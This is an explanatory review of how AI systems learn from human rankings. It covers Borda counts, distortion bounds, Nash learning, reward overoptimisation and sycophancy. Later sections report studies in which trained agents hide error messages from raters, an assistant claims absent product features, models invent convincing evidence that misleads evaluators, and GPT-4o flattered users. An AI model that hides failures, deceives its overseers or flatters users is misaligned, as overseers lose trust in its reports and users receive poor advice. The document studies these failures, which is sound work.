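| Average utility, with only the options tried so far having a record | The noise stays at a fixed level and the total change grows more slowly than the cube root of T | The rankings have almost no noise |

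The proof that learning from current-round rankings can fail uses two sequences of utilities that produce the same rankings on average but have different best options. A simple example comes close to this, changing the best option while barely changing the rankings. With τ = 0.1, if A is better by 1 in half the rounds and B is better by 0.5 in the other half, A ranks first 50.3% of the time and is better by 0.25 on average. If A is instead better by 0.5 in its half and B by 1 in the other, A ranks first 49.7% of the time and is worse by 0.25 on average.

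The problem is manageable when utilities change slowly, because recent rankings then reflect almost the same utilities. The algorithm uses the share of recent rankings in which one option beats another to estimate the gap between their utilities. It then passes these estimates to a standard learning method that requires numerical input.

Accurate rankings of the averages aren't enough for a learner in a changing environment. They always show which option is ahead, but that option may do badly in the next round, and a learner that always picks the current leader could lose every time. The learner needs to spread its choices when the averages are close, and a noise-free ranking doesn't show how close they are.

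Noise in the rankings helps only in moderation. Liu and colleagues' bound on the error of the estimated utilities contains the factor τ(e^(1/τ) + 1)², where the temperature τ sets how noisy the rankings are. This factor is about 14 at τ = 1, 35 at τ = 0.5 and nearly 50 million at τ = 0.1. It also grows at very high temperatures, where the rankings become almost random.

The method's average regret fell over time in a simulated service that routes prompts to four language models. A reward model supplied the utilities, and the rankings came from the noise formula. The other simulations ran for 10 million rounds each, far more than any individual user could rank.

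### Asking people how much better a response is

Developers can ask raters how strong their preferences are instead of inferring strength from the raters' mistakes. Whitfill and Slocum had five raters make more than 25,000 judgements of how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one response with a better one. On a money scale, 5 is meant to be five times as much as 1, whatever the prompt. The researchers divided each rater's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts so that raters who named larger sums didn't count for more.

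In one randomly chosen example, with a value of 6.34, the rejected response to a question about data structures was just the error message "#NAME?". In an example with a value of 0.13, both responses correctly explained what a nuclear family is. The raters reported informally that stating an amount made each judgement take about 6–10% longer.

CDPO trains on these amounts by making the implicit reward gap in DPO match the stated price, w, with the loss

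(β log(π(better)/π_ref(better)) − β log(π(worse)/π_ref(worse)) − w)².

CDPO's squared error in predicting prices for new pairs was 56% lower than DPO's. Some improvement was to be expected because only CDPO had trained on prices, but training on pure noise wouldn't have helped it predict new prices.

In a simulation with a reward model in place of the raters, CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. The prices in that test were exact. With the real data, the advantage was smaller and depended on the measure:

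| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO was no better overall at choosing the preferred response, but it was right more often on pairs with high prices and less often on pairs that differed in style, which is the trade-off the method should make. However, a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, classified the pairs as differing in substance or style, and both trained models lost the great majority of their Arena-Hard comparisons. The results support collecting prices, but they come from one small training setup.

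### Learning from grades, agreement and response times

Some datasets already contain grades. Afsharrad and colleagues use such data to learn boundaries that divide the possible reward gaps into ranges, one for each grade. If the boundaries are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, for example, the chance of a grade below "significantly better" is σ(3 − gap). With a gap of 2, the probabilities are about 20% for "slightly better", 35% for "better" and 27% for "significantly better". The remaining 18% covers ties and preferences for the other response.

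On 448 test pairs, this method predicted the grade to within one level 72.5% of the time. Reward models trained by earlier methods, with boundaries added afterwards, did so at most 48.7% of the time. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the new method made 282 mistakes and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model made 433. The average reward gap in those mistakes was also 87% smaller with the new method. The 87% figure may exaggerate the improvement, because reward scores have no fixed unit and a model with a narrower range of scores will show smaller gaps.

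The results against other methods that use grades were mixed. Afsharrad and colleagues tested three language models with two training datasets and two benchmarks. The best version of their method had the highest average score in seven of the twelve combinations.

Grades also have an upper limit. A good answer can be "significantly better" than a garbled answer or a deadly one, so the learned boundaries between grades can't distinguish an improvement worth 5 from one worth 100 if both are in the top grade.

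*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses signs of preference strength in how people answer, such as how quickly they choose. People often choose faster when their preference is strong, but some people are always fast, so the method only compares times within a group, such as one rater's answers. It ranks the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest preference, then uses the Plackett–Luce formula to train the reward model to give stronger preferences larger reward gaps.

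This information is still ordinal, but it ranks the differences between responses instead of the responses themselves. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, a full order of the differences determines utilities up to the choice of zero point and unit. A partial order may not be enough. If we know only that the medical correction matters more than either style improvement alone, we still can't tell whether it matters more than both together.

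In simulations, the method matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61–83% of the data. On MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons with four judgements per pair, the outcome depended on the source of the strength signal:

- Agreement among the four raters raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points, and the method matched the ordinary reward model with about 30% fewer pairs.
- The raters' own statements that a preference was slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.
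- Response times gave poor results, perhaps because the raters also had to fill in other details about each pair.

Using fewer pairs doesn't necessarily reduce human work, because measuring agreement takes several judgements of every pair. Agreement is also a form of vote share. Four raters will agree about an obvious spelling mistake as readily as about dangerous advice, so the success of this signal doesn't resolve the objection that vote shares can misrepresent importance.

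### How many questions about size are enough

A team may not need to measure how much people value every response. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) studies elections in which voters have ranked the candidates and can answer a few extra questions about how much they value them. Zhao and colleagues apply the paper's result to language models, with queries in place of voters and strategies in place of candidates.

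The team uses the ranking to choose which responses to ask about. Suppose someone has ranked eight responses and values the best at 100. To find out how many are worth at least 50, the team asks for the value of the fourth. If it is worth 30, they ask about the second, and if that is worth 80, they ask about the third. Further searches find the cut-offs at 25, 12.5 and so on. The team can then estimate the value of every response to within a factor of two, except those worth very little.

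If each voter answers on the order of log² m questions, the distortion stays below a constant, however many candidates there are. Even one question per voter reduces the worst-case distortion from order m² to order m for methods that don't choose at random. Each answer only needs to be within a constant factor of the truth. According to *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), a survey of the field, the researchers conjectured that order log m questions per voter would be enough to keep the distortion below a constant.

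The saving is useful only for long lists. Using logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constants, log² m is about 100 for 1,000 options and about 10 for nine, so a team that shows raters nine responses could just as well ask for all nine values.

The questions also have to put different prompts on a common scale. Amanatidis and colleagues prove a similar result for questions such as "Is this at least three times as good as that?", which may be easier to answer than naming a value. For these questions, they assume that each voter's values add up to 1. If the values for each prompt had to add up to 1, a life-threatening medical question would get the same total weight as a request for a limerick, which would remove the difference the team wanted to measure. Prices avoid this if raters use the same monetary scale for every prompt.

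Collecting data on how much better one response is than another helps only if the training algorithm keeps that information. GRPO subtracts the prompt's average reward from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards. With two responses, rewards of 0 and 100 for the medical correction become −1 and 1, and so do rewards of 0 and 0.2 for the style improvement. The update therefore gives both the same weight, even if the rewards are perfectly accurate.

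*GOPO* (2026) replaces rewards with ranks because reward models learn from comparisons and the magnitudes of their rewards may be unreliable. Ranks can be enough to improve the answers to each prompt, and discarding the magnitudes may make training more stable. But when a change improves the answers to one prompt and worsens those to another, the algorithm has no information about which effect matters more.

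## Combining rankings from people who disagree

A reward model usually learns from many people's comparisons, with no information about who made each one. It has to give each response a single score, so when people disagree, the training method determines how much each person's preference counts. Rankings can fail to identify the best model even when they all come from one person, and disagreement between people adds another source of error.

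### How RLHF counts votes

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is. The paper proves that when hidden context affects choices, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the other candidates. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each response any score.

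Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the argument. At the scores that minimise the training loss, no small change to the score of a response y can reduce the loss further. This requires

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y over z),

where z runs over the candidate responses. The right-hand side is the Borda count of y. The left-hand side is the win rate that the reward model predicts for y, which rises with r(y). A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

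Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes a mistake.

| Response | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

The reward model puts B first, although most people prefer A to B. Without C, it would put A first. C could just be a clumsier wording of B, so the winner can depend on how many versions of an answer the developers sampled. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that are similar to others, but developers still have to decide how to measure similarity.

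Under the same arithmetic, people can gain by ranking dishonestly. If C were a bad answer that everyone ranked last, A would win with a Borda count of 80% to B's 70%. The 40% who like B best could make B win by claiming to prefer C to A, which would cut A's count to 60%. Paid raters may have little reason to do this, but people who want to influence a public system might.

Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable over responses that some people love and others hate. In the table, nobody ranks B last. A developer might want this in a general assistant, though Halpern and colleagues note the classic criticism that the method can favour bland options. They also point out that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. This produces the Copeland rule instead, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win and would put A first.

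Neither rule measures how much people benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts the students who need the money.

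Borda count gives the same order as average utility if the differences between people act like random noise with the same distribution for every response. The Pell Grant example violates this condition, because opinions vary far more about the grant than about other content.

### When more consistent raters produce a worse choice

Suppose that 60% of people prefer response A to response B by 0.1, on a scale where utilities run from 0 to 1, and 40% prefer B by 0.9. B is better on average by

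0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30.

Suppose also that each person follows the Bradley–Terry model and chooses A over B with probability σ(β × (utility of A − utility of B)). Here β measures how consistently people choose and is unrelated to the KL penalty.

| Share of comparisons that A wins | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 60% who prefer A | 62% | 88% |
| Among the 40% who prefer B | 1% | almost 0% |
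| Overall | 38% | 53% |

With β = 5, B wins most comparisons and the reward model correctly scores it higher. With β = 20, people make fewer mistakes, but the reward model scores A higher. The change happens at a β of about 16.

The people who prefer B already chose it 99% of the time at β = 5, so greater consistency gives B almost no extra votes. The people who prefer A do so only weakly, and they had often chosen B by mistake. As they become more consistent, their weak preference counts for nearly as much as the other group's strong one.

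### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss using distortion, taking the worst case over all populations of users. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose by the Bradley–Terry model with the same β. The number of people is unlimited, but each may make only one comparison.

Under these conditions, no method can guarantee a distortion below

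(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses. This is about 2.5 for β = 5 and 10 for β = 20.

A population with β = 5 shows where the limit comes from. Just under 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses the special response, and the majority chooses it 38% of the time, so it wins

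0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38 ≈ 50%

of its comparisons. Everyone is indifferent between the other responses, so they also split 50–50. The data look like coin tosses for every pair, and no algorithm can tell which response is special. It has an average utility of 0.2 and the others have 0.08, so an algorithm that misses it gets 2.5 times less than it could have.

Gölz and colleagues suggest a β of about 4.6, at which people choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time. The limit is then 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. The 1% is an assumption, and the true figure could vary with the task.

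They then compare RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in their analysis, with Nash learning from human feedback, a method that trains on win rates without a reward model.

| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β for large β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | Equal to the unavoidable minimum | The same |

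For β = 5 and no KL limit, the upper bound for RLHF is about 6.4, the square of the unavoidable minimum.

A KL limit makes RLHF's worst case much worse because the best response may be out of reach, and the policy must then choose between responses that the reward model has scored badly. An example with β = 10, adapted from the proof, has three responses:

| Group | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 people in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
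| 1 person in 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose c appears in the comparisons thousands of times as often as a or b, so a and b almost always face c. Both nearly always lose, but b wins about 10 times in 10,000, because one person in 1,000 loves it, while a wins about 6 times. The reward model therefore scores b above a.

This does no harm if the policy can choose c. But if the starting model almost never produces c, the KL limit keeps c rare, and RLHF moves nearly all the probability to b. The average utility of b is 0.001, about a hundredth of that of a.

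This case requires a large mismatch between the responses people compared and those the model tends to write. Gölz and colleagues don't know how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the starting model's own responses. If developers choose the two responses in a pair together rather than independently, RLHF's distortion can have no upper limit.

### Nash learning as a game between two policies

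*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model. This model takes a prompt and two responses, and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. It can therefore represent cycles in majority preferences, which single scores can't.

Two players then play a game in which each chooses a policy, both policies answer the same prompt, and each player's payoff is the probability that people prefer the response from that player's policy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can raise their own payoff by switching policy alone. Since the game treats both players alike, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time on average against any other policy.

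Munos and colleagues give an example with three groups, each of which cares about only one pair of responses:

- Group 1 always prefers response 2 to response 1.
- Group 2 always prefers response 1 to response 3.
- Group 3 always prefers response 3 to response 2.

Suppose the groups make up 31%, 34.5% and 34.5% of the population. Response 1 has a slightly higher Borda count than the others, so RLHF without a KL penalty would always give response 1. The equilibrium policy gives responses 1 and 2 with probability 34.5% each and response 3 with probability 31%. A small change in the group sizes would change these probabilities slightly, but could make RLHF always give a different response.

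The game also explains why Nash learning has the lowest possible distortion. The equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons against the policy with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that, for any two policies,

win rate of the first − 1/2 ≤ β × (L × U₁ − ℓ × U₂),

where U₁ and U₂ are their average utilities, L = 1/4 is the slope of the logistic function at zero, and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β is its average slope between 0 and β. If the first policy wins at least half the time, L × U₁ must be at least ℓ × U₂, so U₂ is at most L/ℓ times U₁. This ratio is the unavoidable minimum. For β = 5, ℓ is about 0.099 and the ratio is 2.5.

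The argument doesn't depend on which pairs people compared, as long as the preference model has learned the win rates correctly. It also holds under a KL limit if the limit applies to both players.

Nash learning doesn't fix the example with two responses. Halpern and colleagues note that if one response beats every other by majority vote, the equilibrium always chooses it. With β = 20, Nash learning therefore picks A, as RLHF does. If each person's less preferred response is worth 0 to them, A has an average utility of 0.06 and B has 0.36. This sixfold loss is within the guarantee of 10 but still large.

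When the equilibrium mixes responses, each user gets one at random, regardless of which they prefer. The same question can produce different answers on different days.

The method also requires a preference model that is accurate for many pairs, and the policy must train against an opponent that keeps changing. Munos and colleagues use a mixture of the current policy and the starting model as the opponent. They tested several versions on summarisation, with a language model as the judge. The best version beat an RLHF policy in 60% of comparisons, but a version that trained only against the starting model won 15%. They say the experiment illustrates the method and doesn't show that it is better than RLHF.

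Average utility can also be high when one group's utility is low. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to groups that developers name in advance, including overlapping ones such as parents and people who work from home. The algorithm learns a set of response probabilities for each group and combines them for a user who belongs to several groups.

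The new algorithm was tested on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with one simulated comparison per person for training and other people's ratings for evaluation. Distortion compares each group's average rating with what the best fixed mix of coffees would have given that group, and lower is better. For the worst-off group, it was 1.28 with Nash learning, 1.12 when everyone got a random coffee, and 1.08 with the new algorithm. Nash learning raised the overall average rating but left several groups worse off than random choice did. The new algorithm avoids this only for the groups it is given, and it has to know which of them each user belongs to.

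### What this means for public leaderboards

The Chatbot Arena leaderboard ranks models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes. The first half of RLHF does the same with responses instead of whole models, so Gölz and colleagues point out that their results without a KL limit also apply to the leaderboard. When β is large, the top model's average usefulness could be lower than another model's by a factor of about β.

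Suppose model A gives slightly tidier answers to 60% of requests, while model B gives working code for the other 40%, where A's code fails. If voters pick the better answer consistently enough, A ranks higher even though B is much more useful on average.

It also matters which models are compared. Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, and Gölz and colleagues warn that some ways of choosing pairs remove any upper limit on the loss. These worst cases don't show that any particular ranking is wrong, but they do mean that someone choosing a model shouldn't treat its overall rank as a measure of usefulness. Votes on the kind of task they have in mind are better evidence, because there is less variation to average over, but even those votes don't show how much better one answer was.

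### How much people disagree, and about what

The theory shows how much harm disagreement could do, but the actual harm depends on what people disagree about. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. In the survey, participants rated the importance of several qualities in a model from 0 to 100. They largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, with averages of 86 to 89 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They agreed less about whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. People therefore disagree about whether models should share their values, as well as about which values those should be.

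Many disagreements between raters have ordinary causes. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined examples from two datasets in which raters preferred different answers. The causes included the length and layout of the answer, personal taste in creative requests, and assumptions about what the user already knew or wanted. Raters also disagreed about whether a model should refuse a request, and about which of two refusals was better.

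In *Hidden Consensus* (June 2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues argue that keeping only the most popular answer discards others that most raters also accept, and that forcing raters to pick one can make them seem to agree on a single best answer. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three people saw three answers and could accept as many as they liked. They accepted more than one answer 70% of the time. For 79% of prompts, two or more answers were each accepted by at least two of the three people.

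One example is the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. Either year can be a reasonable answer, depending on what the user means. A system that always gives the more popular year omits another answer that people accept.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and accepting answers at that rate at random would still have given about 80% of prompts two or more answers with majority support. Participants' written explanations are better evidence that they thought about their choices, for example by balancing a moral principle against the risk of losing a job. Chua and colleagues also acknowledge that the sample is small and doesn't represent the country.

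### Treating disagreement as error or as a difference in values

If raters disagree because they make mistakes, there is one right order, and a team should try to recover it. The team can write clearer instructions, train its raters, and collect more votes on each pair. If raters disagree because they want different things, collecting more votes only measures the split more precisely, and clearer instructions may replace the raters' own preferences with the team's.

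*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, sorts the causes into the material, the task design, and the annotators themselves. It also separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn. A team can tell the two apart by comparing how often annotators agree with themselves and with each other. Suppose a pair of responses splits the annotators 50–50. If everyone is guessing, two answers from the same annotator will match about half the time. If half the annotators firmly prefer each response, the same annotator's answers will nearly always match, while two different annotators' answers will still match only half the time.

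The test requires several answers from each person and a record of who gave them. Researchers can also use this record to identify groups of raters with similar preferences, which they can't do with separate anonymous comparisons. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), identifying such groups takes rankings of at least three responses, but Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that two linked comparisons per person can be enough under certain conditions. The limit that Gölz and colleagues prove for all methods assumes one comparison per person, so a method that links each person's answers might do better.

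Even with only anonymous data, the team can look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. They tested it on Anthropic's HH dataset, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On the combined data, the responses explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone. The drop showed that the raters' choices depended on something missing from the model's input.

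They also used the low end of each range as the score, which penalises responses that some raters would strongly object to. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred a harmful response to a safe one in 25% of tests with "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a model into breaking its rules. Using the low-end scores reduced this to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This scoring method could also suppress useful content that a majority dislikes, such as the advice about Pell Grants.

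When people want different things, the team has to decide whether they should all get the same answer. For a question of taste or background, the model can ask what the user wants, offer more than one answer, or adapt to the user's earlier choices. Halpern and colleagues warn that adapting to each person can narrow the information they see and reinforce the views they already hold. Where one rule has to apply to everyone, as with refusing dangerous requests, the team needs to choose a voting rule and explain whose preferences are counted. Otherwise the training loss sets the rule by default.

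## Whether the output people rank first is the one they intend

Even with a perfect optimiser, unlimited judgements and a fair way to combine them, training can only produce the outputs that raters put first. Those can differ from what people want, because raters may:

- miss an error that they would have found with more time or expertise
- see only part of what the system did
- reward something other than quality, such as agreement with the user
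- judge by a standard that the training formula doesn't assume.

A policy that exploits a reward model's errors can also produce outputs that the raters themselves would reject.

### Optimising a reward model too hard

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Tracking human opinion throughout training would have taken too many labels, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label the better response in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on 90% of those labels. When they optimised policies against the smaller models, the gold score first rose and then fell.

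One of their optimisation methods was best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses. The gain in gold score followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1.0 when n is about 150. Keeping the best of 22,000 responses gives a gain of only 0.75, because the extra searching mostly finds responses that the reward model overrates.

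Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

The problem persists with newer models and methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less. It also describes reward models that write out their reasoning before judging. These were more accurate in validation tests than models that gave only a verdict, but the advantage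 shrank and often reversed once a policy was trained against them.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how much extra data helps. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and recorded the highest gold score each reward model could reach through best-of-n selection. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain is strictly proportional to that quantity, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only 41%.

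A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the exact curve is uncertain. But growth in proportion to the number of comparisons, or to its square root, fitted far worse. Aouad and colleagues' theory also suggests that the KL limit, which restricts how far the policy can move, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Both teams found the peak using gold scores, which a real project doesn't have. Such a project would need new human comparisons at several stages of training to see where the benefit stops. Because the experiments used a model in place of human raters, they show how a policy departs from its raters' preferences, but can't show whether real raters prefer what they intend.

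### When raters see only part of what happened

Someone who asks an AI agent to install software may see only a log, whereas a chatbot's user can read the whole answer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *When Your AIs Deceive You* how rankings based on such a log can teach the agent to hide failures. In their example, the agent can add an instruction to a command to hide the command's error messages.

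The table gives invented values for such a case. A hidden failure is slightly worse than a visible one because the user doesn't know to fix it.

| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation works | Success | 6 | 6 |
| It fails and the agent shows the error | Error | −5 | −5 |
| It fails and the agent hides the error | Nothing | −6 | −3 |
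| The agent never tries | Nothing | 0 | −3 |

An empty log could mean a hidden failure or no attempt. The rater thinks these are equally likely, so they value the log at −3, the average of −6 and 0. This is 2 higher than the value of a visible error, so under the Bradley–Terry model the rater prefers the hidden failure to the visible error 88% of the time.

If half of all attempts succeed, an agent that tries and reports its errors is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 on average. An agent that tries and hides its errors is worth 0, but the rater values it at 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Training therefore favours the agent that hides its errors, and more comparisons make this result more certain. A more suspicious rater, who thought an empty log meant a hidden failure more than five times in six, would prevent this by ranking the visible error higher.

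A rater can also be too suspicious. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a successful installation leaves no message, and a distrustful rater assumes the agent skipped it. The agent then gets more reward by printing a long log that the user doesn't want to read. The researchers call this overjustification, and they call hiding failures deceptive inflation. They compare overjustification to a student who spends a whole meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next step.

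They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, a policy that RLHF wrongly rates best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly best policy that RLHF would reject. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and also covers DPO.

Training could correct for the rater's limited view if the developers knew what the rater believed on seeing each log. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected method found it in three, one of them by luck. Even knowing the rater's beliefs exactly may not be enough. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off its error messages, so comparing logs can't reveal how much the rater would mind the agent doing that.

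Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a similar situation with people. A shopping assistant knew the features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. The researchers trained two versions of Llama-3-8B with DPO, using a larger language model as the simulated customer. For one version, the simulated customer compared conversations right after deciding what to buy, and for the other, it first learned whether the product met its requirements, which the researchers call hindsight.

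Then 200 people each used one of the two versions and rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers next learned whether their purchase had the feature they needed, and everyone rated the assistant again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the facts (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the facts | 2.65 | 3.71 |
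| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A decision was worth −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. In the first ratings, the two assistants scored almost the same, with the worse one slightly ahead. In the second ratings, the worse one was more than a point behind.

In *Machine Bullshit*, the same team (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what the assistant told customers about products whose key feature was present, absent or unknown. After training on immediate feedback, the rate at which it claimed that an absent feature was present rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. For unknown features, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

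The assistant still seems to have known the facts. Its answers to the researchers' multiple-choice questions largely reflected what it knew about the products, but what it told customers no longer did. The two papers tested the same trained models, so they aren't independent evidence. The feedback used in training was simulated, although the human ratings show that real customers were also satisfied until they learned the facts.

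### When raters miss mistakes in plain view

Raters can also be wrong about material they can see in full. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long passages and with programming problems. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could check the raters' judgements against them.

They trained two 7-billion-parameter models. For the passages, they trained one reward model on general votes from Chatbot Arena and another on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests.

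The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Measure | Passages, general reward | Passages, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, in percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
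| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were correct barely more often than before. With the task-specific reward, evaluators choosing between two answers did worse than chance.

The evaluators' comments help explain this. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, and sometimes switched sides halfway through. After training, they were coherent and cited convincing evidence that the model had made up. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. The students spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

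In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of the flawed reward. The answers improved and misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

The programming result is weaker evidence about human rankings because its reward came from two simple tests, which are cruder than most reward models. The models were also small, and the evaluators had little time. Later work has found related effects but hasn't repeated this experiment on the strongest models. *RLHS* and *Machine Bullshit* used models of about the same size, so they don't show how often today's most capable models mislead people in this way. More capable models make fewer mistakes on problems like these, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to find.

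### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Raters may prefer an answer that supports what the user already believes. A model that tends to give such answers is usually called sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training can turn a mild bias among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

Suppose a user states something false, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. Raters prefer agreement in 60% of comparisons, and nothing else affects their choice. The Bradley–Terry model then gives agreement a reward advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With a KL constant of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.41/0.1), or about 58, which raises the rate of agreement from 20% to 94%.

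By the same calculation, agreement with the false claim falls from 20% to about 0.4% if 60% of raters prefer the correction. Training also has little agreement to amplify if the starting model almost never agrees with the claim.

To see which direction is more common, Shapira and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. With best-of-n selection, increasing n made agreement more common on these prompts and less common on the rest.

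Truthful answers were therefore preferred on most of the prompts, which counts against the idea that preference training always produces flattery. But a model that learns to support a user's mistake on a third of such questions still gives poor advice.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is stronger when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake. If they are right, this would matter for datasets such as Llama 2's, whose raters wrote their own prompts.

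### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update's training and the decision to release it.

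The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and the company believed that the new reward and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its early assessment was that several changes contributed, including fresher data and the use of memories from earlier conversations, so the account doesn't show that the ratings alone caused the problem.

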